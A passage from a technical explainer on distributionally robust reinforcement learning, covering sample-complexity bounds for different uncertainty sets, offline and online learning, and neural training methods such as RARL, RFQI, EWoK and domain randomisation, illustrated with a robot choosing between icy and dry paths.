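| Uncertainty set (γ = 0.99, ρ = 0.1) | Value of the left bank | Value of the right bank | Cost of choosing wrongly |
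|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 90.9 | 0.9 |
| Total variation | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chi-square | 0 | 36 | 36 |

Under the chi-square set, nature can lower the left bank's success probability to zero, so the robot never gets out that way. On the right bank, a probability of about 0.006 remains, which is enough for the robot to get out eventually. After that it is safe, because a chi-square set cannot change a transition that is certain under P0. The learner has to distinguish the same two probabilities from samples as in the ordinary problem, but choosing the wrong bank reduces the return by 40 times as much. Under the total variation set, nature can also return the robot to the dip at every later step, so there is little value in climbing out or in learning which bank to use.

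KL sets can also turn a small difference in P0 into a large one in the worst case, and they are sensitive to rare transitions as well. Let p be the smallest positive probability anywhere in P0. For a radius below 1, Wang and colleagues, in the 2026 paper on KL sets cited earlier, prove an upper bound equal to the ordinary bound multiplied by

1 + min{exp(ρ/p), √ρ/p, 1/p} + √ρ/(1 − γ)

Their lower bound, for radii from 1 − γ up to log(1/p), multiplies the ordinary bound by

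max{1, ρe^ρ/(1 − γ), ρ²(1 − γ)/p}

The table puts all of these next to each other, with γ = 0.99, ρ = 0.1 and ε = 1.

| Uncertainty set | Samples per state and action, lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁶ | 10⁶ |
| Total variation | 10⁵ | 10⁵ |
| Chi-square | 10⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁷ |
| KL, p = 0.05 | 1.1 × 10⁷ | 3.9 × 10⁷ |
| KL, p = 0.001 | 1.1 × 10⁷ | 3.5 × 10⁸ |

On the ice, a radius of 0.1 lets the slip probability rise from 0.05 to 0.15 under total variation, 0.12 under chi-square and 0.17 under KL. These differences are too small to explain a hundredfold difference in data.

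In the last row, with p = 0.001, the two KL bounds differ by a factor of about 30. Nobody knows whether rare transitions require as much data as the upper bound at this radius or whether a better proof would lower it. Earlier bounds were much looser. Wang and colleagues note that the first ones contained a factor of exp(1/(1 − γ)), which is about 10⁴³ at γ = 0.99.

The extra data requirement disappears when the radius ρ is very small or very large. When ρ is below both (1 − γ)² and p, Wang and colleagues' upper bound equals the ordinary bound. When ρ reaches log(1/p), only the worst possible path matters, so the agent only needs to know which next states are possible. Seeing each of them once is enough, so the bound drops to SA/p and no longer depends on ε. In the ice example, 90 crossings give a 99% chance of seeing at least one slip.

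The known bounds are similar if the actions in a state share one budget, as in s-rectangular sets. The slides for *Sample Complexities of S-Rec DR-RL* (2026) give SA/((1 − γ)⁴pε²) for KL, chi-square and related sets. An earlier bound for KL grew with S²A², which is 17,900 times SA for the sepsis model. In a simulated inventory problem, the gap to the best policy roughly halved each time the data quadrupled, as the theory predicts.

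### Learning from a fixed dataset

A dataset rarely covers all states and actions equally. Let μ be the share of the dataset that belongs to the rarest state–action pair. Shi et al. extend their total variation result to this case, and the total number of transitions becomes

1 / (μ(1 − γ)² max{1 − γ, ρ} ε²)

If all pairs are equally common, μ is 1/(SA) and the result is the same as for free sampling. If the rarest pair makes up one transition in a million, the total at γ = 0.99, ρ = 0.1 and ε = 1 is 10¹¹. If one pair is missing, the bound gives no guarantee, however much data is collected.

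Agents can often avoid this requirement by staying away from actions they know little about. In robust learning, they also have to guard against a real difference between source and target. Double pessimism takes the worst case over both kinds of error:

max_π min_{Q ∈ 𝒞} min_{P ∈ 𝒰(Q)} (expected return of π under P)

Here 𝒞 is a confidence set of kernels Q that could plausibly have produced the data, and 𝒰(Q) is the uncertainty set of radius ρ around Q.

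Suppose the robot has a log of 2,000 trips over the ice with 100 falls, 2,000 trips on the dry path with no falls, and five trips over a footbridge with no falls. Crossing the footbridge is worth 9. The table accounts for limited data with the 95% likelihood regions from earlier, and for the shift with the KL set of radius 0.0207.

| Path | Shift only | Limited data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
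| Ice | 4 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Dry path | 6 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Footbridge | 9 | −9.8 | −15.5 |

Each column leads to a different choice. A robust planner that treats its estimate as accurate takes the footbridge, because a KL set built on five safe trips contains no model in which the robot falls. A planner that accounts only for limited data rejects the footbridge but takes the ice, which is a poor choice if the ice gets worse. A planner that is pessimistic about both limited data and changing conditions takes the dry path.

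Searching over two nested sets can be slow, so many algorithms instead compute the robust backup from the estimated kernel and subtract a penalty. The penalty shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of times the action occurs in the data. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Shi and Chi, 2024) combines a penalty of this kind with robust value iteration for KL sets.

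With double pessimism, the dataset no longer has to cover everything. It has to cover the states and actions that the best robust policy visits, under every kernel in the uncertainty set. Theorists call this robust partial coverage, and they measure it by the largest value of

(share of time the policy spends at s,a under P) / (share of the dataset at s,a)

over all states, actions and kernels P in the set. The data requirement grows with this ratio. In the example, five trips over the footbridge are no obstacle, because the best robust policy never goes there.

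The condition is stricter than its counterpart in ordinary learning, which involves only P0. Suppose under one kernel in the set, the dry path floods and the robot spends 5% of its time in water. If water accounts for 0.1% of the dataset, the ratio is 50. If nobody recorded a flood, the ratio is infinite, even if the dataset contains millions of dry trips. Historical records often have this gap because people avoid the conditions that a robust policy has to prepare for.

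### Learning by live interaction

An agent that can collect its own data has a reason to try the footbridge, since a few more crossings would show whether it is safe. Algorithms that learn through live interaction therefore tend to be optimistic about actions they have not tried, while staying pessimistic about how the deployment environment may differ from the training environment.

Theorists measure an agent's progress by its regret, which is the sum, over K episodes, of the gap between the best robust value and the robust value of the policy used in each episode. The average gap goes to zero if regret grows more slowly than K, but if regret grows in proportion to K, the agent never learns a near-optimal policy.

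*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proves that learning from live interaction can fail where sampling states at will succeeds. The cause is support shift, where states that matter in deployment never occur in the training environment, so no amount of exploration can reach them.

For example, suppose a patrol robot receives a reward of 1 per step on a road for 100 steps, and never leaves the road in the source environment. The uncertainty set adds the possibility that the robot slides into a ditch at the start, with probability 0.05. The ditch has two ramps. One leads to a slow track with a reward of 0.5 per step, and the other leads to a dead end with no reward. The robot does not know which ramp leads to the track.

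The ditch is worth 50 with the good ramp and 0 with the other, so the choice changes the robust value by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. But the source produces the same data whether the good ramp is the left or the right one. Whatever the agent does, it loses at least 1.25 per episode on average in one of the two cases, so its regret there is at least 1,250 after 1,000 episodes and at least 2,500 after 2,000. With free sampling, the agent could identify the good ramp by requesting one transition from each.

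Lu and colleagues construct a family of problems with total variation sets and show that any algorithm has, on at least one of them, regret of order ρHK, where H is the number of steps per episode. They add that a similar problem arises when the agent can reach some states only extremely rarely in the source environment. Earlier algorithms for live robust learning avoided this problem by assuming that the agent already had a policy that explores well. A 2022 paper claimed regret of order √K for total variation sets when the agent can reach every state in the source environment, but Lu and colleagues found an essential flaw in its proof.

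### Assumptions that make live learning possible

Lu and colleagues restore learning with the vanishing minimal value assumption. Rewards are nonnegative, and in at least one state the best robust value is zero. The worst state is then worth zero, so the dual formula for total variation becomes

W = max_α { E₀[min(V, α)] − ρα }

which contains only an average under P0. The agent can estimate it from states that it actually visits.

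If the uncertainty set is a full total variation ball, the worst-case dynamics move the patrol robot past the ditch and straight to the dead end, where it earns nothing whatever it does. The ramps then don't affect the robust value, so the robot doesn't need to learn about them. If the target environment does contain the ditch, the robot may take the wrong ramp, but the guarantee still holds because the robust value already includes that loss.

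The assumption suits tasks where the agent cannot recover from failure. At the original fork, a trip ends after a fall, and adding 50 to every outcome makes a fall worth 0 without changing any decision. If the robot can get up and make more deliveries, the fallen state has a positive value that depends on what the robot does next, and the assumption may not hold. Lu and colleagues point out that it holds in many problems with sparse rewards, and that it is broader than the "fail-state" assumption in earlier work on fixed datasets. In their inventory example, a shop whose backlog grows too large enters an emergency state that it cannot leave.

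Their algorithm repeats a simple cycle. It estimates the source's kernel from the transitions so far, computes robust values with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, follows the resulting policy for one episode and adds the new data. Regret grows as √K, so four times as many episodes only double it. The number of interactive samples needed for a policy within ε of the best is

min{H, 1/ρ} × H²SA/ε²

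For H = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the horizon factor is 10⁵, compared with 10⁶ for an ordinary MDP. This is the same tenfold reduction as with free sampling.

Later work has looked for weaker assumptions. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Lu and colleagues also treat sets that limit how much each probability in P0 can be multiplied. A next state with zero probability under P0 keeps zero probability throughout such a set, so the same algorithm does not need a state worth zero. *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (2025) covers a broad class of sets that includes chi-square and KL balls. Under minimal assumptions, it gives an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, and a nearly matching lower bound.

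These results use uncertainty sets that exclude the hard cases. No model in a KL ball around the patrol robot's source environment includes a ditch, so the guarantee does not cover a target environment with one. Rare states also still require a lot of data. If the robot reaches an icy bridge on one trip in 50 and slips there with probability 0.05, it slips there about once in 1,000 trips.

A designer with a suitable simulator can more simply start some episodes in the ditch. Many simulators allow this, and it makes live interaction almost equivalent to sampling freely from any state. But the designer has to anticipate the ditch, and the simulator has to model the ramps correctly.

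### Large state spaces and long-run averages

All of these bounds grow with the number of states and actions, so they are too large to be useful for a robot with a camera. Linear function approximation replaces the table of states and actions with d known features. If the kernel is built from d shared factors, as in the d-rectangular sets described earlier, the agent only has to learn about those factors, so the data requirement depends on d instead of the number of states and actions. Lu and colleagues cite several papers from 2024, including two by Liu and Xu, that develop this approach for fixed datasets and live interaction. The resulting bounds hold only if the features describe the dynamics correctly.

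Some systems run indefinitely and are judged by their average reward per step. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is undefined in this setting, because γ would be 1. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces it with the mixing time t, roughly the number of steps after which the starting state no longer matters. For KL sets and a related family, the bound is SAt²/ε² samples, provided that the nominal process mixes within t steps under every fixed policy. With t = 50 and an accuracy of 0.1 reward per step, the bound is 250,000 samples for each state-action pair. Two algorithms achieve it. One solves a discounted problem as an approximation, and the other changes every kernel in the set so that each step has a small probability of jumping to one fixed "anchoring" state.

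## How are robust policies trained with neural networks?

Robust value iteration stores a table with one value per state and searches the uncertainty set for every state and action in every round. This is impractical when the state is a list of continuous numbers. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot often used as a test task, the state has 11 numbers, including joint angles and speeds. Dividing each into ten intervals would give 10¹¹ states. Neural networks therefore replace the table. One network, the policy, picks actions, and another, the critic, estimates their value. Both generalise from the states they were trained on to similar ones.

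Finding the worst kernel is harder. The search starts from the nominal kernel P0, but a simulator only returns a next state for a given state and action, not the probabilities of all possible next states. Many physics simulators are also deterministic. A KL ball around a deterministic transition contains only that transition, whatever its radius, so a planner that used it would ignore every possible shift. A total variation ball does include transitions to other states, but computing the worst case over it requires the lowest value of any state, and a continuous space has too many states to check.

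The methods below replace the exact minimum with a quantity they can estimate from samples. That quantity determines which uncertainty set the policy is actually trained to handle.

### Training against a learned opponent

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, gave nature's role to a second neural network. They reasoned that errors in a simulator act like extra forces. More friction than expected, for example, is a force at the contact points against the direction of motion. Their method, RARL, alternates between two steps:

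1. Hold the opponent fixed and train the policy to earn a high return while the opponent pushes the robot.
2. Hold the policy fixed and train the opponent, whose reward is the negative of the policy's.

The designer decides where the opponent's forces act and how strong they can be. On Hopper, the opponent could push only the foot. It learned to hold the robot back in mid-air and, when the foot touched the ground, to counteract gravity and reduce friction. The second attack resembles a slippery floor, which the designer had not programmed.

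The implied uncertainty set contains every transition kernel that the allowed forces can produce, and the maximum force acts as its radius. Both networks act simultaneously, so the opponent's push cannot depend on the policy's current action. The same push therefore applies to every action in a state, which makes the set s-rectangular rather than (s,a)-rectangular.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random seeds. In the unaltered simulator, the best RARL policy had a return of 5,854 on a two-legged walker, compared with 5,418 for the best policy trained without an opponent. On Hopper and a swimming robot, RARL's return was about 1% lower. When the researchers changed mass and friction after training, the RARL policies kept more of their return than the policies trained without an opponent. Recent papers use RARL mainly as a baseline, but engineers still apply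 the alternating scheme with newer training algorithms, as in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025).

An opponent can also alter actions. Besides the random replacement described earlier, Tessler and colleagues proposed a version that blends the policy's action with the opponent's. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, do without a second policy network. They allow a change δ of at most ε in each component of the action and train a critic Q on the worst one:

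Q(s,a) ← r(s,a) + γ E[ min_δ Q(s′, a′ + δ) ]

The algorithm approximates the minimum by taking a few steps in the direction that lowers Q fastest, so it doesn't need the extra experience that a separate opponent would. An ordinary critic measures performance without disturbances, and the designer chooses how to weight the two critics. In one version, if the two critics would push the policy in conflicting directions, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of each update.

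### Building the worst case into the training targets

RFQI, short for robust fitted Q-iteration, needs only a fixed dataset from the source. Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, designed it for total variation balls. The dual formula already reduces the search over distributions to a search over one number, but a separate search for every state and action would still take too long. RFQI trains a network g(s,a) to output that number for all of them:

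1. Assume a fail state with no reward and no way out. The lowest value anywhere is then 0.
2. Train g to minimise the average of max(g(s,a) − V(s′), 0) − (1 − ρ)g(s,a) over the dataset.
3. Give each recorded transition the target r + γ[(1 − ρ)g(s,a) − max(g(s,a) − V(s′), 0)].
4. Fit the critic Q to these targets, set V(s) to the highest Q in each state, and repeat from step 2.

At the fork, adding 50 to every outcome makes a fall worth 0. Suppose ρ is 0.05. On the ice, g settles at 60, the value of arriving. A safe crossing gets the target 0.95 × 60 = 57, and a fall gets 57 − 60 = −3. Weighted by their probabilities, these targets average 0.95 × 57 − 0.05 × 3 = 54. Subtracting the added 50 gives 4, the exact worst-case value. Targets from single crossings work here because g already combines information from all the crossings. The same steps give 3.2 for the dry path, so the robot takes the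 ice, as it did with the exact total variation set.

Panaganti and colleagues tested RFQI with 20 seeds on Hopper and on Cartpole, where a cart has to balance a pole. When the stiffness of Hopper's leg joint changed, RFQI lost less return than ordinary methods and a "soft-robust" method, which trains on data from several kernels in the uncertainty set. On Cartpole, RFQI did about as well as the soft-robust method while using data from only one kernel.

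### Choosing bad next states from the simulator

EWoK leaves the learning algorithm alone and changes what the simulator returns. Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2024), in *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, start from the worst kernel in a KL ball, which, as shown earlier, shifts probability towards next states with low values. A program can imitate this kernel without knowing P0:

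1. From the current state and action, simulate N possible next states.
2. Pick one of them with probability proportional to exp(−V(s′)/κ).
3. Continue from that state, and train with any ordinary algorithm.

A smaller κ puts more weight on bad next states. Using the same κ everywhere gives the penalised form of the KL set described earlier.

The result depends on the number of samples, N. At the fork, κ = 80.3 should raise the slip probability from 0.05 to 0.10. With N = 1 the program has no other samples to choose from, so the probability stays at 0.05. With N = 10 it rises only to about 0.091, because in 60% of cases none of the ten simulated crossings includes a fall. The experiments used 10 or 15 samples and had to add random noise to the simulators, since ten copies of the same next state would offer no choice either.

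EWoK was tested on a simulated walker, using ten seeds with one learning algorithm and five with another. The tests changed the lengths of the thigh and torso and raised joint damping to as much as 100 times its training value. Under these changes, EWoK generally kept more return than the same algorithm without it, but it earned less on the running task when nothing had changed. Training took about six hours instead of five. The method needs to restart the simulator from the same state many times, which is impossible with a real robot.

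### Altering a learned model

If only a fixed dataset is available, an opponent has no simulator to interfere with. RAMBO, which Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes introduced in *RAMBO-RL* (2022), first fits a model P̂ of the dynamics to the data. It then alternates between changing the model to lower the policy's value and improving the policy inside the changed model. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the constraint on the changed model P:

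average over the dataset of TV(P̂(·|s,a), P(·|s,a))² ≤ ξ

where TV is the total variation distance and ξ is the budget. All states and actions share this budget, so the set is not rectangular. Changes also cost less where data are scarce. Take the earlier log of 2,000 trips over the ice, 2,000 on the dry path and five over the footbridge. Making every footbridge crossing end in a fall uses up 5/4,005 ≈ 0.00125 of the budget. On the ice, the same amount raises the slip probability only from 0.05 to 0.10.

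RAMBO mainly protects against limited data. *RAMBO-RL* reported state-of-the-art results on the standard benchmarks of its time, but those benchmarks test a policy in the environment that produced the data, so they do not measure robustness to changes in dynamics.

Later work also alters learned models but limits how far a predicted next state may move. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) traces this idea to a 2024 paper that defines the uncertainty set using a transport cost, as in the Wasserstein distance. Such a set works even when the model predicts a single next state, and designers can state its size in physical units.

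### Steering a generative model towards bad futures

A model that predicts one step at a time takes its own predictions as input, so small errors accumulate. A diffusion model generates a whole stretch of a trajectory at once, starting from random noise and removing a little of it in each of N steps. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, steer this process towards low returns. Their method, AD-RRL, repeats four steps:

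1. Run the policy in the training environment and save the trajectories.
2. Train the diffusion model on them, along with a network that predicts a trajectory's return.
3. Generate ten-step trajectories from real starting states. At each denoising step, shift the states slightly in the direction that lowers the predicted return.
4. Train the policy on the generated trajectories with an ordinary algorithm.

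The intended uncertainty set is the one behind CVaR, applied to whole trajectories. No trajectory may become more than 1/α times as likely as before, where α is the share of worst trajectories that the designer wants to prepare for. One budget covers the whole trajectory, so the worst case is milder than if nature could choose separately at every step. To stay within it, the algorithm sets the size of each shift to

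c = √( 2 log(1/α) / (N gᵀΣg) )

where g is the gradient of the predicted return and Σ describes the noise in that step. But the derivation checks the limit only at the centre of each shifted step. Random noise can carry a trajectory further in the same direction, where the ratio of probabilities is higher, so the generated trajectories can fall outside the set.

Foffano and colleagues trained on five tasks with unaltered physics, using 1.5 million steps and five runs per method. The table gives the mean returns on four of the tasks before the physics were changed. It leaves out the fifth, balancing a pendulum, on which several methods reached the maximum of 1,000. PolyGRAD is the same kind of diffusion method without the steering. PPO and TRPO are ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms, CPPO adds a CVaR constraint to PPO, and M2TD3 trains against the worst physical parameters in a given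 range.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-RRL | 3,280 | 4,126 | 4,358 | −4.0 |
| PolyGRAD | 3,347 | 3,879 | 3,489 | −4.5 |
| TRPO | 3,270 | 2,015 | 3,091 | −6.2 |
| PPO | 2,999 | 2,408 | 1,894 | −5.2 |
| CPPO | 2,596 | 2,173 | 2,164 | −6.1 |
| PPO with randomised simulators | 2,316 | 2,429 | 2,385 | −15.8 |
| M2TD3 | 362 | 3,117 | 2,948 | −21.3 |

AD-RRL matched or beat the other methods in most tests that varied mass, friction, gravity or motor gearing, depending on the task. Part of this lead may come from better learning in general, since AD-RRL was already far ahead on Walker before the physics changed. Hopper gives a cleaner comparison because PolyGRAD was slightly better than AD-RRL there with unaltered physics but worse after the changes, which suggests that the steering itself helped.

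M2TD3 overtook AD-RRL on Walker under altered physics when given twice as much training data. AD-RRL also took 3 days and 20 hours to train per task on a data-centre GPU, while PPO took about half an hour on a laptop.

### Adding robustness after training

Herremans and colleagues leave training unchanged and make the agent more cautious when it acts. The agent first learns a policy, a critic and a model of the dynamics. Before each action, it simulates several plans. After every predicted step, the algorithm moves the predicted state a short distance in the direction that most lowers the critic's value estimate. The agent then takes the first action of a plan that does well under these worsened predictions. The method is meant to guard against all next states within a chosen distance of the prediction, and the designer can change that distance without retraining.

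The altered states and new plans can lead to situations not covered by the model's training data. The agent therefore keeps several models and stops a simulation early when their predictions differ too much. Without this precaution, the method did worse on one task than the original policy.

The tests changed torso mass and friction in Hopper, and damping and gearing in Reacher, a robot arm. Each test used five seeds and 20 episodes per trained policy. The modified agent's returns fell less steeply than the unmodified agent's, whether one parameter changed or two changed together. Planning without the bad predictions often added no robustness, though on Reacher it accounted for much of the gain. On Hopper, the improvement held over a range of distances but declined at larger ones.

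Planning takes time while the robot is moving. Planning 20 steps ahead on Hopper took 0.09 to 0.15 seconds per action, depending on the GPU, which allows roughly 7 to 11 actions a second. In the listed settings for the robustness tests, the planner looks 40 steps ahead.

| Method | What changes | Implied uncertainty set |
|---|---|---|
| RARL | forces on chosen points | kernels that those forces can produce |
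| Nie and colleagues | actions, by up to ε | kernels that nearby actions produce |
| RFQI | training targets | total variation ball for each state and action |
| EWoK | choice among simulated next states | KL, as a penalty |
| RAMBO | learned model | average total variation distance over the dataset |
| AD-RRL | generated trajectories | CVaR over trajectories, approximately |
| Post-hoc planning | predicted next states | states within a fixed distance |

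### When the two players do not settle

Alternating training can cycle forever, even when each player learns its best reply to the other. Suppose the two paths at the fork share a total variation radius of 0.05, as in the earlier example. If the robot takes the ice, the opponent learns to put the whole shift there, which makes the ice worth 4 and the dry path 6. The robot then learns to take the dry path. The opponent moves the shift to the dry path, which makes the ice worth 7 and the dry path 3.2, so the robot goes back to the ice and the cycle repeats. The best robust policy is the mixture found earlier, which takes the ice with probability 14/29.

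Large neural networks make this worse, because the return depends on their parameters in complicated ways. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 result that RARL can be unstable even with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, one of the simplest problems in control theory.

One remedy is to restore the order of moves in the max-min problem. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) points out that RARL treats the two players as moving simultaneously. In a Stackelberg game, one player moves first and takes the other's reply into account. A robot that took the adversary's reply into account at the fork would find the 14/29 mixture.

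Other researchers add random noise to the updates so that training can escape bad equilibria, or they strengthen the opponent gradually. QARL, a 2024 method, starts with an opponent that acts partly at random and makes it more rational over time.

### Opponents that are too strong

Pinto and colleagues warned that an unreasonably strong opponent can always stop the robot from doing its task. The policy then learns little, because every attempt fails. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) adds that the opponent may learn faster than the policy, even if its forces are reasonably limited. Wu and colleagues saw the result in a simulated walker, which spent much of its training close to the ground and barely moving.

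RACER trains the opponent to attack less strongly when the robot is already in a risky state. The opponent's reward becomes −(r + R(s)), where r is the robot's reward and the risk R(s) grows as the robot passes set limits, such as a minimum torso height. On the walker's running task, weaker attacks in risky states gave higher and steadier returns than an opponent that ignored risk, while stronger attacks in those states made training much less stable. However, the policy trains less on hard pushes when the robot is close to falling, which is when a real push does the most damage.

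RACER also penalizes disagreement between its critics. The underlying algorithm, SAC, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating. Attacks make the two disagree more, which can lower the estimate SAC uses even when the average stays the same. For example, estimates of 5 and 7 give 5, while estimates of 1 and 11 give 1. The penalty applies to the squared difference between the critics, scaled by the typical size of their estimates.

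To test the result, Wu and colleagues froze each trained policy and trained a new opponent against it. The table gives mean returns and standard deviations over five seeds.

| Method | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |
| RARL | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |
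| CAT (gradually stronger opponent) | 229 ± 24 | 144 ± 71 | 193 ± 14 | 301 ± 21 |
| MixedNE-LD (noisy updates) | 233 ± 42 | 135 ± 215 | 227 ± 54 | 238 ± 180 |

RACER has the highest mean on every task, and it also led in tests without the opponent, where properties such as mass and friction varied. But the margins are small for five seeds. On Hopper-Stand, RACER leads QARL by 45 points, and both have standard deviations above 190. RARL, the oldest adversarial method, beats CAT and MixedNE-LD on all four tasks and QARL on two, so the results also cast doubt on some earlier remedies.

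The evidence that the penalty on critic disagreement improves robustness is weak. With penalty strengths of 0, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³ and 10⁻², the robustness scores on Walker-Run were 214, 239, 264, 205 and 216. The standard deviations were around 50, so the peak at 10⁻⁴ may be due more to chance differences between seeds than to a better setting.

*Taming the Adversary* restrains the opponent without a hand-tuned penalty. The opponent's objective is the robot's accumulated cost divided by the accumulated squared size of the disturbances. A push of size 1 that adds 3 to the robot's cost scores 3, while a push of size 2 that adds 8 scores 2. The opponent gains by pushing harder only if the robot's cost grows faster than the square of the push's size.

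These remedies make training more stable, but they do not help the designer determine which disturbances are realistic. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) notes that earlier adversarial methods assume a well-tuned uncertainty set. Its method is meant to train a useful policy even if the opponent can choose unrealistically hard conditions.

### Shifts that the opponent cannot produce

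Training against a strong opponent can still fail if the opponent attacks in the wrong way. Suppose the robot at the fork trains in the source, where the ice is worth 7 and the dry path 6. With probability α, an opponent replaces the robot's choice with the worse one. Choosing the ice is then worth 7(1 − α) + 6α = 7 − α, and choosing the dry path is always worth 6, so the robot prefers the ice for every α below 1. This training does not prepare the robot for the target, because the opponent can send it down either path but cannot make the ice more slippery.

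Disturbance forces also cannot imitate every change in dynamics. An extra kilogram on a robot's torso adds about 10 newtons of weight and makes the torso harder to speed up or slow down. An opponent that pushes only on the foot cannot reproduce this combination exactly. Even so, in Pinto and colleagues' tests, Hopper policies trained against such an opponent coped better with changes in torso mass than policies trained without one. Training against one kind of disturbance can therefore help with another, but this has to be tested in each case.

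The usual remedy is to give the opponent more ways to interfere. Pinto and colleagues suggest letting it change friction or mass directly, which a simulator allows. This brings the implied set closer to the expected shift, but the designer again has to know what might change. EWoK and AD-RRL do not need a list of physical parameters. Their bad outcomes come from the simulator's noise or from a model of past trajectories, which limits how far those outcomes can depart from the training environment. Foffano and colleagues suggest that this limit is why AD-RRL's performance drops under extreme changes.

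### What an approximate minimum guarantees

The guarantee of robust value iteration depends on finding the true minimum. Any kernel that a learned opponent finds gives a return at least as high as that minimum, so the return in training is an upper bound on the policy's robust value, but the designer needs a lower bound. Suppose an opponent may raise the slip probability to 0.10 but has only learned to raise it to 0.06. The robot then takes the ice because it appears to be worth 6.4 in the worst case, although the ice's true worst-case value is 4.

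Training a new opponent against the frozen policy, as Wu and colleagues did, gives a tighter bound because the new opponent can find weaknesses that the first one missed, though it may still miss some.

Several methods have theoretical guarantees, but the conditions for these rarely hold with neural networks. RFQI's error bound requires data covering everything any policy might do in the source, and networks that can closely represent both the robust values and g. EWoK's estimated kernel converges to the worst one if the policy stays fixed and the algorithm computes every value exactly. Nie and colleagues prove that their method reaches the best policy under similar conditions, but their practical version finds δ by gradient steps, which can stop at a change that is not the worst.

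Post-hoc planning has no guarantee beyond one step, because its critic comes from ordinary training and estimates each state's value as if nothing would go wrong afterwards. But Herremans and colleagues argue that the ordinary and robust values often agree for the most dangerous states. For instance, a fallen Hopper has a value of 0 under both.

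## Is training on randomised simulators enough?

The usual way to prepare a humanoid robot for the real world involves no search for a worst kernel. Engineers use domain randomisation, which *FADA* (2026) describes as standard for humanoid walking and whole-body control. It works as follows:

1. Choose the physical parameters to vary, such as mass, friction, motor strength and delay.
2. Choose a range for each parameter and a distribution over that range.
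3. At the start of each episode, draw a value for every parameter. Most of them stay fixed until the episode ends.
4. Update the policy with an ordinary learning algorithm to raise its return, then go back to step 3.

Let J(π, P) be the expected return of policy π under kernel P, and let ν be the distribution over simulators. The two objectives are then

domain randomisation: max_π E_{P∼ν}[ J(π, P) ]

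worst case: max_π min_{P∈𝒰} J(π, P)

The average is easier to optimise because each simulated episode is a fair sample of it. The two objectives can favour different policies. Suppose the probability of slipping at the fork is 0.05 in 90% of the simulators and 0.10 in the other 10%.

| | Slip 0.05 | Slip 0.10 | Average | Worst tenth of simulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy path | 7 | 4 | 6.7 | 4 |
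| Dry path | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A robot trained with domain randomisation crosses the ice, while one trained on the worst-case objective takes the dry path. For a single choice like this one, randomising has the same effect as training in one simulator with the average slip probability, 0.055.

### Averaging over the worst simulators

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) trains neural networks on the average return over the worst share ε of kernels, a criterion described earlier. Setting ε = 1 gives domain randomisation, and the objective approaches the worst case as ε shrinks towards zero. At the fork, the robot takes the dry path for any ε below 0.3.

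In each round, the algorithm draws 240 simulators and runs the policy once in each. It updates the policy using all the runs for the first 100 rounds, and only the runs with the lowest returns after that. Using only the lowest-return runs from the start made learning unstable, because the policy did not explore enough to find good behaviour.

Rajeswaran and colleagues varied torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia in Hopper and tested the policies across a grid of these parameters.

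| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average parameters | 1,710 | 414 |
| ε = 1 (plain average) | 3,224 | 1,354 |
| ε = 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,833 |
| ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 2,848 |
| ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 2,633 |

Randomisation alone nearly doubled the mean return. Training on only the worst tenth of runs then reduced the mean by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile. Both figures were lower when training used only the worst twentieth (ε = 0.05), perhaps because that left just 12 runs per update. In another test, a policy trained with a fixed torso mass still coped with a broad range of masses, but varying the mass during training improved its performance. All these tests were in simulation.

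The algorithm ranks single runs, so it cannot distinguish a bad simulator from bad luck. At the fork, 5.5% of trips over the ice end in a fall, and the worst tenth of trips average −23, far below the average of 4 for the worst tenth of simulators. The algorithm would avoid the ice even if every simulator slipped with probability 0.05. This probably matters less on Hopper, where luck comes mainly from the starting position and the policy's random choices.

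### What memory adds

Because the simulator stays the same for a whole episode, the robot can learn about the current kernel from its past experience. Suppose the robot makes many deliveries in one simulator. If it always takes the ice, it earns 6.7 per trip on average. If it knew which simulator it was in, it would take the dry path only in the slippery ones and earn an average of 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 6 = 6.9.

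A robot with memory can get part of this gain. It starts by giving a 10% probability to the ice being slippery, and the dry path becomes the better choice for the next trip once that probability exceeds one third. Two falls never raise it that far, but three falls in the first 13 trips do. Real robots often get clues sooner and with less harm. For a robot hand, the first moments of contact can reveal an object's weight or how fast a finger moves.

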